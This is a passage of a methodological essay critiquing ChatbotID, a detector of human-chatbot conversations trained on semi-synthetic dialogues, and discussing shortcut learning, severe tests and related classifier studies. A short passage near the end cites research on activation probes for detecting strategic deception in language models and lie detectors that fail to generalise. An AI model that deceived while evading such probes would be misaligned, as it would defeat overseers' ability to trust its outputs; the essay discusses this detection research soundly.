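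The missing F1 scores also suggest that the WildChat test data contain only one class. The WildChat table gives only accuracy, while the tables that compare detectors on the semi-synthetic datasets also give F1. F1 combines precision, the share of the detector's positive labels that are right, and recall, the share of actual positives that it finds. Yi and colleagues define human-human dialogues as the positive class, so if the test data had none, recall would be zero divided by zero and F1 would be undefined. The omission is only a hint, because the ablation table leaves out F1 too.

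Suppose two detectors each recognise 79% of human-chatbot conversations. Detector A wrongly labels 10% of human-human conversations "chatbot", and detector B does so for 70%. On 1,000 conversations of each type, they would do as follows:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chatbot conversations labelled "chatbot" | 790 | 790 |
| Human-human conversations labelled "chatbot" | 100 | 700 |
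| Accuracy on the human-chatbot conversations alone | 79% | 79% |
| Accuracy on all 2,000 conversations | 84.5% | 54.5% |
| Share of "chatbot" labels that are correct | 89% | 53% |

Detectors A and B would score equally well on a test that used only human-chatbot conversations, but B is barely better than guessing. On a dating site where 5% of conversations involve a chatbot, a warning from A would raise the probability of a chatbot from 5% to 29%, while a warning from B would raise it to only 5.6%.

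A detector can recognise human text far more reliably than LLM text. Koike and colleagues tested the detector OUTFOX on 500 human essays and 500 LLM essays. When the LLM essays came from a program designed to evade detection, OUTFOX recognised 98.8% of the human essays but only 24.8% of the LLM essays, so its accuracy on the human essays alone would have made it look almost perfect.

The ranking in step 2 has the same weakness. Many detectors compute a score for each text and label it "LLM" if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more "LLM" labels, which can raise accuracy but never lower it on a set without human dialogues. Some detectors at the bottom of the table may therefore rank low only because their thresholds were stricter.

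### An estimate of the false alarm rate

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how often ChatbotID mistakes a person for a chatbot on semi-synthetic data. Let $A$ be the accuracy on a test set with equally many dialogues of both types, and let $r$ be the share of human-human dialogues that the detector recognises. With human-human dialogues as the positive class,

$$F_1 = \frac{r}{r + 1 - A}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{F_1(1 - A)}{1 - F_1}$$

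The false alarm rate is $1 - r$, and the share of human-chatbot dialogues recognised is $2A - r$. After training on DailyDialog alone, ChatbotID had an accuracy of 82.28% and an F1 of 83.40% on MultiWOZ, which gives a false alarm rate of about 11% and a recognition rate of about 76%. The corresponding rates are 10% and 78% for PersonaChat, and 12% and 73% for Taskmaster-1. On this estimate, ChatbotID is much more like detector A than detector B, and it recognises real chatbot conversations about as often as semi-synthetic ones from an unfamiliar dataset.

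The estimate is fragile, however. A one-point change in the F1 for MultiWOZ would move it by about six points. It also depends on which class counts as positive. The paper defines F1 with human-human dialogues as the positive class, but elsewhere it uses the label 1, which software usually treats as positive, for chatbots. If the software treated chatbots as positive here, the false alarm rates would be 22% to 27% and the recognition rates for chatbots would be 88% to 90%. The 79% on WildChat would then be a clear drop. For ChatbotID's main result on PersonaChat, the formula gives an $r$ above 100%, so either that test set was unbalanced or the two scores are inconsistent.

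A larger uncertainty is whether these rates would hold for human conversations that resemble WildChat. In the training data, people mostly exchange short messages about daily life or bookings. A detector trained on these might attribute any long, orderly answer to a chatbot, including a programmer's 300-word reply to a colleague's question. Zhou and Rui tested their dialogue detector on a similar change, from dialogues to long answers written by human experts and by ChatGPT. Its accuracy was 96% to 99% on the dialogues and 78% to 93% on the answers, depending on their subject. ChatbotID might do about as well, but nobody has published the corresponding figure.

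### OUTFOX does as well without measuring influence

To classify an essay, OUTFOX retrieves ten labelled essays on similar topics, five by people and five by LLMs. It then gives these examples to an LLM, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, and prompts it to judge whether a human or a language model wrote the new text. Another version includes some examples written to evade detection. OUTFOX does not look for influence between speakers. Yi and colleagues do not explain how they adapted this procedure to conversations, including which examples they supplied.

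ChatbotID leads OUTFOX on WildChat by 0.68 percentage points. The combined standard deviation of the two results is $\sqrt{1.53^2 + 0.60^2}$, or about 1.64, so the lead is about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Averages are somewhat more reliable than single runs, but the paper reports five runs in the main text and three in the appendix. Even with five, the lead would be smaller than its standard error of 0.73. These figures cover only the variation between runs, and choosing other conversations from WildChat would add more variation.

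The two detectors were much further apart on semi-synthetic data that neither had trained on:

| Test data | ChatbotID | OUTFOX | ChatbotID's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | 83.84% | 72.29% | 11.55 |
| Taskmaster-1 | 80.59% | 76.39% | 4.20 |
| MultiWOZ | 82.28% | 78.64% | 3.64 |
| WildChat | 79.12% | 78.44% | 0.68 |

ChatbotID's lead nearly disappears on the real conversations in WildChat. If the lead came from one-way influence, and real conversations also had that influence, the lead should have persisted. Its near disappearance would be consistent with the lead coming from something found only in the semi-synthetic dialogues.

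The smaller lead over OUTFOX has other possible explanations. OUTFOX may have an advantage on WildChat because gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the LLM it relies on, also wrote the replies in a quarter of the conversations. OUTFOX may also label more human conversations "chatbot" than ChatbotID does, which a test containing only chatbot conversations would not reveal. ChatbotID led RoBERTa-MPU, the fine-tuned text classifier, by 11 points on WildChat, about the same as its lead of 10 to 11 points on the three unfamiliar semi-synthetic datasets. So at least part of what ChatbotID learned seems to carry over to real conversations.

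OUTFOX recognises 78% of these conversations without any measure of influence, so a score of 79% is little reason to believe that ChatbotID uses one. The two detectors could still rely on different cues, OUTFOX on wording and ChatbotID on influence, and they might fail on different conversations.

### Did ChatbotID use influence at all?

Yi and colleagues report no ablation on WildChat, though it would have been the obvious way to support step 3. On the semi-synthetic datasets, adding the Granger loss raised accuracy every time, and the same comparison would have been easy to run on WildChat's real conversations. If a version trained without this loss also recognised about 79% of them, training on influence would have contributed little to the result.

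The paper also reports no Granger tests on WildChat, although its original evidence for one-way influence came from such tests on 200 DailyDialog conversations. Repeating them on real conversations would have tested the claim directly, without a detector. WildChat has about 38,000 conversations of more than ten rounds, which is enough data for a test with a short lag.

The detector itself may not have measured influence either. The paper is unclear about whether ChatbotID still runs Granger tests after training, but it probably doesn't, because the paper describes a single forward pass. The tests need a sentiment score for every message, and Yi and colleagues get those scores from an LLM, which would take further passes.

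If the finished detector only reads the text, neither the researchers nor the detector ran a Granger test on any WildChat conversation. The detector could still respond to influence, since an LLM that reads a whole conversation may detect how the mood of one message relates to the next. Training it to predict Granger test results may have made this more likely. But this is a hypothesis about how the model works internally, and the accuracy on WildChat does not test it.

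### Most WildChat conversations are too short for the test

If ChatbotID instead runs the Granger tests on each new conversation, most of WildChat would be unusable. About 59% of the conversations have a single round, so there is no later user message for the chatbot's reply to influence.

A Granger test needs at least five rounds, even with a lag of 1. Zhao and colleagues do not state how many conversations reach that length, but their other figures set an upper limit. Let $p$ be the share with five to ten rounds. The 3.7% with more than ten have at least 11 each, and the remaining multi-round conversations have at least two each. Since the mean is 2.54 rounds,

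$$0.59 \cdot 1 + 0.037 \cdot 11 + 5p + 2(0.373 - p) \leq 2.54$$

This gives a $p$ of at most 0.27. Adding the 3.7% of conversations with more than ten rounds means that at most about 30% of WildChat conversations are long enough for any Granger test. The true share is probably lower, because some of the long conversations go well beyond 11 rounds. Fewer than 3.7% can have the 17 rounds needed for a lag of 5.

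Yi and colleagues removed dialogues below a minimum length, such as 20 turns, from the training data, but they mention no such filter for WildChat. If they used one, the 79% applies only to a small and unusual part of WildChat, conversations of ten rounds or more. If they didn't, most of the correct answers probably came from conversations too short to measure the claimed signal.

Without a filter, the result would also be surprisingly high, because ChatbotID's accuracy was only about 60% on semi-synthetic dialogues of one to five turns. Real ChatGPT replies are much longer than messages in casual chat, so a few rounds may contain enough text to identify an LLM. Or the detector may tend to label short conversations as chatbot conversations. If it correctly classified 79% of short human-chatbot dialogues but only 41% of short human-human ones, its accuracy would be 60% on a balanced set and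 79% on WildChat.

If ChatbotID does use Granger results as input, tests that cannot run might also affect its answers. If a failed test counted as "no significant influence", every short conversation would appear to have no influence from partner to user, which is half of the pattern that supposedly identifies a chatbot. The detector could then have labelled conversations "chatbot" partly because they were short. This is speculative, but the code might show how failed tests were handled.

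One round is enough to recognise many LLMs from the text. Zhou and Rui built a detector without Granger features and tested it on dialogues involving GPT-4o. Its accuracy was 86% after one message and one reply, and a version trained on single rounds reached 88%. These dialogues were closer to the detector's training data than WildChat is to ChatbotID's, so the figures are not directly comparable with ChatbotID's. But they show that the text gives a detector plenty of evidence before the user has had a chance to react.

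### Which LLM wrote the replies?

The chatbot replies in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both made by OpenAI. The replies in the training data came from an unspecified LLM, which may have been GPT-4 or Meta's Llama-2. If it was GPT-4, ChatbotID could have learned how OpenAI's models write and recognised the same patterns in WildChat. Its success on real conversations would then be unsurprising, whether or not chatbots influence their users.

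If Llama-2 wrote the training replies, the result is more impressive, because the detector also had to work on an LLM it wasn't trained on. Influence still wouldn't be needed to explain it. Zhou and Rui trained their detector on text from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and it was 96% accurate on Gemini 2.0 and 97% on DeepSeek-v3, neither of which was in its training data. LLMs from different companies apparently write similarly enough that a detector trained on the text of some can recognize the text of others.

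### What the result rules out

The WildChat result counts against one version of the artifact explanation, which is that the detector recognises semi-synthetic dialogues only by the mismatches that fixed user turns create. For example, Mara mentions a collision that appears nowhere in the conversation. WildChat users were responding to what the chatbot had written, so such mismatches should be much rarer there. A detector that relied on them alone would have labelled most of WildChat "human", but ChatbotID labelled 79% of it "chatbot".

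This inference assumes that ChatbotID would label far fewer than 79% of comparable human conversations "chatbot". The estimates of 10% to 27% on semi-synthetic data make that likely, though they come from a different kind of conversation. If the assumption holds, at least one cue that ChatbotID learned from the semi-synthetic corpus also occurs in real conversations with ChatGPT and helps to identify them.

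That cue may not be one-way influence, so step 4 does not make the argument valid. A detector can learn several cues, including an artifact that works only on the training data and a habit of LLM writing that works everywhere. It would then succeed on WildChat because of the writing habit, even if the pattern of influence in its training data came entirely from the fixed user turns.

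## When does success on real data confirm a classifier's signal?

Researchers often train a classifier on artificial data because real data are scarce, then test it on real data to see whether it learned anything useful. Success on this test is strong evidence that the classifier did not learn only artifacts of how the training data were constructed. Data from another source should not contain those artifacts, so a classifier that had learned nothing else would be right about half the time on a test set with equally many items of each class. If it is right much more often, it has learned something else as well.

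This reasoning works even if nobody knows what the artifacts are. The people who make a dataset can rarely list every artifact they have left in it, but data of a different origin should lack all of them. Success on such data, called transfer, is therefore better evidence than success on more data made in the same way.

But the "something else" need not be the signal the researchers had in mind, since a classifier can rely on several cues at once.

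### A detector with two cues

Suppose a chatbot detector gives each conversation a score based on two cues. The first, $x_1$, is one-way influence, and the second, $x_2$, is a habit of LLM writing, such as a fondness for long, orderly answers. The score is a weighted sum:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Within each class, both cues vary from one conversation to the next with a standard deviation of 1. On average, human-chatbot dialogues score $d_1$ higher than human-human dialogues on the first cue and $d_2$ higher on the second. If the cues are independent and normally distributed, the average scores of the two classes are

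$$D = \frac{w_1d_1 + w_2d_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}$$

standard deviations apart. With a threshold halfway between them, the accuracy on a balanced test set is $\Phi(D/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

Let $d_1$ be 1 and $d_2$ be 1.8 in the training data. The best weights are then proportional to 1 and 1.8. Now suppose that one-way influence was an artifact, so that in real conversations $d_1$ is 0. The writing habit is as common as before, and the detector keeps its weights:

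| Cues the detector uses | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on real data |
|---|---|---|
| One-way influence only | 69% | 50% |
| Writing habit only | 82% | 82% |
| Both | 85% | 78% |

On real conversations, the detector that uses only influence does no better than chance, as expected from the argument from transfer. The detector that uses both cues still gets 78% right, although half of what it learned doesn't help. It would do better without the influence cue, which now only adds noise.

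The values of $d_1$ and $d_2$ are invented, but the resulting accuracies are close to ChatbotID's 82% to 87% on semi-synthetic dialogues and 79% on WildChat. The WildChat figure probably covers only human-chatbot dialogues, so the comparison is loose. The drop from 85% to 78% would not reveal the problem either, because accuracy usually falls somewhat on unfamiliar data even when every cue is real.

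### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In a well-known case of this kind from medical imaging, several groups reported early in the COVID-19 pandemic that their AI systems could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined such systems with explainable-AI techniques, which show what a model's decision depends on. It found that the systems relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* gives arrows on the image as one possible confounder.

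The problem came from the training data. The images of COVID-19 patients were often from one collection and the other images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label. The systems did worse on images from new hospitals, as one would expect if some of their shortcuts worked only in the original collections. But DeGrave and colleagues also warned that good results at a new hospital would not have been enough to show that a system was sound, because some shortcuts work there too.

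Suppose hospitals tend to X-ray their sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image. If 80% of the COVID-19 images and 20% of the others carry the mark, a program that detects only the mark is 80% accurate on a balanced test set. It will be just as accurate in any other hospital with the same practice, even though it has learned nothing about lungs. Testing it there would rule out quirks of the first hospital's equipment as the source of its accuracy, but not a practice that both hospitals share.

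WildChat is like the second hospital. It lacks the training data's fixed user turns, but the replies in both datasets are LLM-generated.

### What a convincing test needs

Success on real data confirms the claimed signal if the classifier would probably have failed had the signal been spurious. In practice, this means testing on both classes, checking that the classifier's success depended on the signal, and ruling out other cues that could explain it.

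A test set with only one class undermines even the argument that a classifier relying on an artifact would fall to chance on real data, because a classifier that finds no trace of the artifact may still give the right label by default. This could matter for ChatbotID, which is supposed to identify a chatbot by the absence of influence on the user.

Adding human-human dialogues solves this only if they resemble the human-chatbot ones. If WildChat were one class and DailyDialog the other, a detector could do very well by distinguishing requests for essay help from small talk. The real test set would then contain a new shortcut unrelated to the training data. Matching the classes on topic, length and purpose prevents such shortcuts, and Zhou and Rui's live conversations were at least matched on topic.

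Matching can't remove every rival cue. If LLMs write differently from people, a detector can always use that difference in the LLM's half of a conversation instead of influence. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the detector would have succeeded without the claimed signal, for instance by removing the signal and repeating the test. If the accuracy stays the same, the detector's success is not evidence for the signal, even if it is useful in practice.

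### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo develops the underlying idea most fully in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). On her account, data support a claim only if they agree with it and come from a severe test, one that would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. A teacher learns little about whether a pupil can multiply from an exam with the answers printed on the back, because even a pupil who can't multiply would be expected to get a perfect score.

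Mayo does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, but a likelihood ratio expresses a similar idea in numbers. It divides the probability of a result if a hypothesis $H$ is true by its probability if the alternative, $\bar{H}$, is true. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on $H$ after a result $E$ are the earlier odds times this ratio:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\bar{H} \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\bar{H})} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \bar{H})}$$

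Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the claimed signal is real and the detector uses it. Under the alternative, the signal is spurious, and any success on real data must come from the detector's other cues. Before the test, the two are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1.

Suppose the detector has a 0.8 probability of succeeding on real data if the signal is real, and 0.75 if only the style of LLM writing transfers. The ratio is 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07, so a success raises the probability of $H$ from 50% to about 52%. If researchers could design the test so that style did not help, the probability of success without a real signal might be only 0.1. The ratio would then be 8, and the same success would raise the probability of $H$ from 50% to about 89%.

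| Probability of success if the signal is real | Probability of success if it is spurious | Probability of a real signal after success | Probability of a real signal after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 52% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% | 18% |

Passing or failing the easier test gives little evidence about whether the detector's signal is real. It would take about 32 independent successes on such tests to match the evidence from one success on the severe test. More samples of ChatGPT conversations would not count as independent, since the same writing habits would let the detector succeed on all of them.

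The WildChat result seems more persuasive than 52% because readers naturally compare the claimed signal with the hypothesis that the detector learned only artifacts, under which success is unlikely. Suppose three explanations are equally likely at first: a real signal, a spurious signal with a transferable style, and artifacts alone. If their probabilities of success are 0.8, 0.75 and 0.1, then after a success the explanations have probabilities of about 48%, 45% and 6%. The last explanation is nearly ruled out, but the other two are still almost equally likely.

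These probabilities are only illustrations, but OUTFOX reached 78% without any measure of influence, which puts the WildChat test much closer to the first row of the table than to the second.

### Tutoring and emotion recognition

Other classifiers trained on synthetic conversations often work on real ones, though the results are uneven. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) generated conversations between mathematics tutors and students, trained simple classifiers on them to predict how a session went, and tested the classifiers on real sessions.

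They compared several ways of generating the conversations. In one, an LLM wrote the whole conversation. In the others, a separate model first planned the sequence of moves, such as giving a hint or asking a question, and the LLM then put the plan into words. The most successful planner was a generative flow network. This kind of model learns to produce a variety of sequences, each with probability proportional to its score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on the kind that scores highest.

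The table gives the best result for each method in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes so that a classifier can't do well by always choosing the more common label:

| Outcome to predict | Trained on real sessions | Flow network plus LLM | LLM alone | Always the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's confusion resolved | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Student had a breakthrough | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
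| Session went off topic | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For the first two outcomes, classifiers trained only on synthetic sessions closed most of the gap between the uninformed baseline and classifiers trained on real sessions. For the third, whether a conversation has gone off topic, they barely improved on the baseline. A classifier trained on real sessions predicted this outcome well, so real sessions do contain usable signs of it. Failure to transfer therefore does not prove that a signal is absent from real data, because the synthetic data may have represented it poorly.

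Plain accuracy would have hidden the failure on the third outcome, because a baseline of 0.48 implies that more than 90% of the real sessions had the same label.

Asthana and colleagues did not establish which cue carried over. Their classifiers received both a numerical representation of the text and a label for each move, and the published comparison doesn't separate them. But the variety of the conversations, and not just the LLM's wording, must have affected what the classifiers learned. The reinforcement-learning planner used the same LLMs to write its conversations, and its output resembled the flow network's in surface features such as message length. Yet classifiers trained on its conversations scored only 0.29 on whether the confusion was resolved, about what one gets by always choosing the less common label.

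The evidence from emotion recognition is less direct. In *Can Large Language Models Generate Effective Datasets for Emotion Recognition in Conversations?*, Kaplan, De Castro Carneiro and Wermter (2025) used a small LLM to write dialogues and label the emotion of each line. They trained three classifiers on these dialogues, then trained them further on the real training data of three established benchmarks. The final scores reflect both stages, so they do not show how well the classifiers would have performed if trained on the synthetic dialogues alone.

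The extra training raised the F1 score, weighted by how common each emotion was, in 17 of 18 comparisons with classifiers trained only on the real data. The changes ranged from −1.2 to +3.1 percentage points, and the improvement was statistically significant for two of the three classifiers. The "real" dialogues came from the television series *Friends* or from scripted recordings, so the comparisons did not test spontaneous conversation.

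Kaplan and colleagues did not test which cues were responsible, but one of their results makes it doubtful that the synthetic and real dialogues express emotions in the same way. A classifier trained only on the scripted recordings scored 65% on other recordings from that set but 17% on one set of synthetic dialogues with the same emotion labels. Training on synthetic dialogues may have helped the classifiers learn general features of conversation, even if the cues for particular emotions were quite different.

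### Detecting conflicts in what a user asks for

*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, by Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), comes closer to testing a specific shortcut. They trained a small LLM to detect when a user's latest message conflicts with an earlier request. In their example, a user planning a quiet trip with children adds a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The model classifies each message as compatible with what came before, an open revision of it, or a conflict that the user doesn't acknowledge.

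The training data consisted of 2,487 examples based on WildChat conversations. Real users wrote the last message in the compatible examples, but an LLM wrote it in the revisions and conflicts. A model could therefore have learned to recognise LLM-written messages instead of conflicts.

The test data did not have this shortcut, because human annotators wrote the conflicting messages and added them to real conversation histories. They had to write these messages because they found no clear implicit conflicts when they first reviewed the WildChat sample. On 300 test examples, training raised the model's macro-F1 from 46% to 81% and the share of implicit conflicts it recognised from 13% to 84%. A model that had only learned to detect LLM writing would not have improved much on this test, so the result is good evidence that the model did not rely on that shortcut.

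Success on real data is weaker evidence against a related artifact. The annotators' messages may have been tidier than those of ordinary users, and a model might have learned to use that difference. But annotators wrote most of the revisions as well as the conflicts, so tidiness could only have helped it separate compatible messages from the rest. The test set had 87 compatible messages, 86 revisions and 127 conflicts. A model that recognised every compatible message and guessed between the other two labels would reach a macro-F1 of about 67%. The trained model reached 81%, which suggests that it learned something about the difference between a revision and a conflict.

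Wang and colleagues also investigated what the model relied on. They compared its explanations with the annotators' and found that it identified the conflicting requirements more often than models trained on other synthetic data. This is encouraging, though an LLM's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. They also removed the chatbot's replies from the histories, which lowered the score by only about 2.5 points. That fits the claim that the model compares the user's own requests. A more direct check would have been to give the model only the last message, since it should then be unable to detect a real conflict, but their main experiments do not include this.

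### Probes on a model's activations

The most extensive tests of rival cues in this group concern a different kind of classifier, the probe, which is small and reads an LLM's activations, the numbers the LLM computes as it processes text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which an LLM's answer could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training texts. Five of the six test sets came from people and included doctors' reports, social media posts and conversations with chatbots.

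The best-known measure for such probes is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main probe reached an average AUROC of 0.916. Each test set was half high-stakes and half low-stakes, so this score reflects errors on both classes. At a threshold that falsely flagged only 1% of low-stakes texts, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones.

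The first training texts GPT-4o wrote relied heavily on telltale words, so McKenzie and colleagues varied the texts' language, length, tone and style and filtered out those with the most revealing vocabulary. They also trained a classifier on word statistics alone, and it did far worse than the probe on the test sets, so individual words were not enough to explain the probe's success.

Some words still misled the probe. When a user mentioned picking up a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, the probe classified the message as high-stakes, and deleting "emergency" reversed the decision. Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes led it to classify serious situations as low-stakes. The probe had learned a signal that works on real text, along with shortcuts that work only some of the time, and an average AUROC does not show how much each contributed.

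GPT-4o labelled the test sets as well as the training data, so another possibility is that the probe learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, including any peculiarities. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels about 87% of the time and with each other about 78% of the time, which makes this less worrying. But the test sets excluded texts that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, which real conversations would include.

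The severity of such a test also depends on its negative examples. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, 2025) reported that a probe for deception caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of chats unrelated to deception. Honest responses in situations that invite deception would be harder negatives, and they would better show whether the probe detects deception or just the situations where it occurs. The paper's AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for telling honest from deceptive responses bear more directly on this question.

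In other studies, cited in a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, lie detectors failed to generalise from one type of lie to another. One hypothesis the post considers is that the detectors learned the wrong features because they were trained on off-policy lies, which the model under study did not produce of its own accord. The fixed user turns in ChatbotID's training data create a similar mismatch on the user's side.

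## What other traces can semi-synthetic conversations leave?

Semi-synthetic conversations lack the chatbot's influence on the user, and they also differ from real ones in other ways. An LLM writes the replies under a prompt that steers it towards certain content, and the human messages between those replies come from another conversation. A detector can learn traces of these differences alongside the claimed signal or instead of it.

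Suppose a trace occurs in a share $p_C$ of human-chatbot dialogues and a share $p_H$ of human-human ones, and a detector answers "chatbot" whenever it finds the trace. On a test set with equally many dialogues of both types, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p_C - p_H)$$

On a test set that contains only human-chatbot dialogues, the detector's accuracy is $p_C$. If real conversations lack the trace, $p_C$ drops and the detector visibly fails, but if they contain it, the detector keeps working for the wrong reason.

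### One model's style and its prompt

*SPADE* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which presents five ways of making dialogues to train chatbot detectors, gives an example from MultiWOZ. A person playing the booking system tells a customer about a cheap hotel with parking and asks, "Do you like me to book it?" An LLM's version of the reply describes the hotel as "budget-friendly" and asks, "Would you like me to proceed with the booking?" A detector could learn to recognize the LLM's smoother phrasing without learning how the speakers affect each other.

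The marks vary between LLMs. When Zhou and Rui compared conversations on the same topics, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 tended to use words such as "absolutely" and "love", while Llama 3.1 more often used "actually" and "heard". The most prominent word in the human conversations was "know". Their detector still recognised text from two LLMs outside its training data, but its average error rate rose from 1.5% on the LLMs it was trained on to 3.7% on these two.

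The unfamiliar LLMs wrote their dialogues by the same method as the familiar ones. SPADE instead compares different methods using the same two LLMs, GPT-3.5 and Llama 70B. Li and colleagues trained a small neural network on conversations that an LLM had written in one go from a description of the customer's goal. Its F1 was 0.99 on more conversations of this kind and 0.91 on conversations between two LLMs, but only 0.59 on human conversations that an LLM had reworded. A network trained on reworded conversations reached 0.95, so they are not especially hard to detect.

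A change of method can therefore reduce a detector's accuracy much more than a change of model. The comparison is rough, because SPADE trained its detectors on about 1,200 dialogues and Zhou and Rui trained theirs on more than 80,000. The smaller training set probably made SPADE's detectors more fragile.

Larger differences between training and test data can make a detector almost useless. Li and colleagues also tested a text classifier on dialogues from two other customer-service collections, with a third LLM, Gemini 1.5, as the writer. When trained on reworded conversations, the classifier had an F1 of 0.33 on both collections, the score a program gets on a balanced test set by giving every dialogue the same label. Training on both reworded and goal-based conversations raised the F1 to 0.80 on one collection and 0.50 on the other. The writer, the topics and the style of the human text all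 changed at once, so these figures do not show how much each change affected the results.

A prompt can also give an LLM information that its character should not have. In a trial for SPADE, Llama 70B played the booking system, and its prompt included a version of the customer's goal. It offered a room for "6 people for 3 nights" before the customer had mentioned either number. The prompt for ChatbotID's task dialogues may also have included the goal, in which case its LLM could have made the same mistake. ChatGPT had no such description of what WildChat users wanted, so their conversations should not contain this trace.

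Other traces of a prompt look like personality. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared human counselling conversations with ones that LLMs had written in whole or in part. The human conversations came from ESConv, a collection of chats between people in distress and trained peer supporters. The supporters talked about their own experiences in 11.9% of their messages, as Tom does when he tells Mara about his failed driving tests. An LLM counsellor did so in 0.0% of its messages when the prompt told it not to offer personal stories, and in only about 2% with a prompt that lacked this instruction.

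Much of this gap may come from the counsellor's role rather than the LLM. Professional counsellors also avoid personal stories, and in a collection with edited messages from real professionals the figure was 1.2%. But ChatGPT presumably seldom tells personal stories either, so a detector that treats them as a sign of a human would often be right about real chatbots too. The reason would be unrelated to influence, though, and a scammer could defeat the detector by adding one line to a prompt.

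The generating model's style is the trace most likely to help a detector on WildChat. The effects of the researchers' prompt should mostly disappear there, because WildChat's users wrote their own requests.

### Messages that answer a missing reply

In an invented exchange, Jonas writes to his friend Ines that he is taking his parents out to dinner on Friday. Ines asks whether his mother still refuses to eat fish, and Jonas answers, "No, she got over that years ago." The replacement procedure deletes Ines's question, and the LLM, which has seen only the opening message, asks what kind of food his parents like. Jonas's answer stays the same, so it doesn't fit the new question. This mismatch can also affect later replies, because the LLM has to continue from it. The LLM might conclude that his mother has recovered from an illness and reply that it is glad to hear it.

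Task dialogues can easily stop making sense when an LLM replaces some of the messages, because later messages often depend on a particular outcome. In an example from SPADE, a hotel has no room for a four-night stay, so the customer asks for two nights instead. An LLM that writes the reply without seeing this second request has no reason to say the hotel is full. It will probably confirm the four nights, and the customer will then ask for a shorter stay without any apparent reason.

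Yi and colleagues do not report how often such misfits occur. The nearest figures come from SPADE, where LLMs filled in every reply of the booking system in human dialogues. An automatic evaluator approved 97.2% of GPT-3.5's results and 98.9% of Llama 70B's for coherence and fluency. It checked whether the generated text fitted the earlier conversation, but not whether the customer's next message fitted the generated text. SPADE's LLMs could also see the customer's later messages, and Llama was instructed to consider what the next one implied. The LLM in ChatbotID's procedure saw only earlier messages, so misfits were probably more common there.

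Even rare misfits add up over a long conversation. If each user message after the first has a 10% chance of visibly not fitting the reply before it, a dialogue of $T$ rounds contains at least one misfit with probability $1 - 0.9^{T-1}$. A detector that finds every misfit and never raises a false alarm would then have these accuracies on a balanced test set:

| Rounds | Share of human-chatbot dialogues with a misfit | Accuracy |
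|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 60% |
| 8 | 52% | 76% |
| 12 | 69% | 84% |
| 18 | 83% | 92% |

ChatbotID's reported accuracy on DailyDialog rises from 60% to 76%, 83% and 87% across its four length groups. Misfits alone could produce such a rise, although the close match in the first three groups proves little because the 10% is an assumption.

ChatbotID's semantic loss may even have trained it to detect mismatches between replies and the fixed user turns that follow them. For this loss, an LLM marked each training dialogue for unmet user goals, inconsistent facts, contradictions of common sense and incoherent reasoning. Yi and colleagues treat these as weaknesses of chatbots, but a fixed user turn that doesn't fit the reply before it can produce all of them, however capable the chatbot is. Adding the semantic loss to the classification loss raised accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. It is unclear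 how much of that gain came from real weaknesses of the LLM and how much from the replacement procedure.

Misfits should be much rarer in real conversations, though some WildChat users may ignore a reply and make an unrelated request, which could look like a misfit to a detector.

### Messages written for a person

People may write differently when they know a machine will read the message. They might leave out greetings, give orders or paste in a page of text. The users in semi-synthetic dialogues were writing to other people, so their messages would show little of this.

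The mismatch can't help a detector on its training data, because both versions of a dialogue contain the same user messages. It becomes a problem on a test set that combines WildChat with human-human dialogues from elsewhere. A detector could then recognise people who know they are talking to a chatbot. That would be useless against romance-baiting, because victims believe their partner is human and presumably write as they would to a person. In this respect, semi-synthetic dialogues are closer to the intended use than WildChat is.

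The size of the addressee's effect on what people write is hard to isolate. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, compared user messages from seven public collections of human-chatbot conversations. None contains conversations between people, so the comparison cannot isolate this effect, but it does show how strongly the circumstances of a conversation shape what people write. In one collection, HH-RLHF, paid crowd workers talked to a chatbot as part of a task. A classifier that saw only the users' messages could distinguish HH-RLHF from each of the other collections with at least 95% accuracy.

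Suh and Chang also trained an LLM to imitate the users of each collection. The LLM trained on HH-RLHF was the worst at predicting the users in every other collection. Like HH-RLHF's users, the people who wrote PersonaChat and the written part of Taskmaster-1 were crowd workers, so ChatbotID's training users may differ from WildChat's because of the task and the payment as well as whom they were addressing.

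### Length, formatting and filtering

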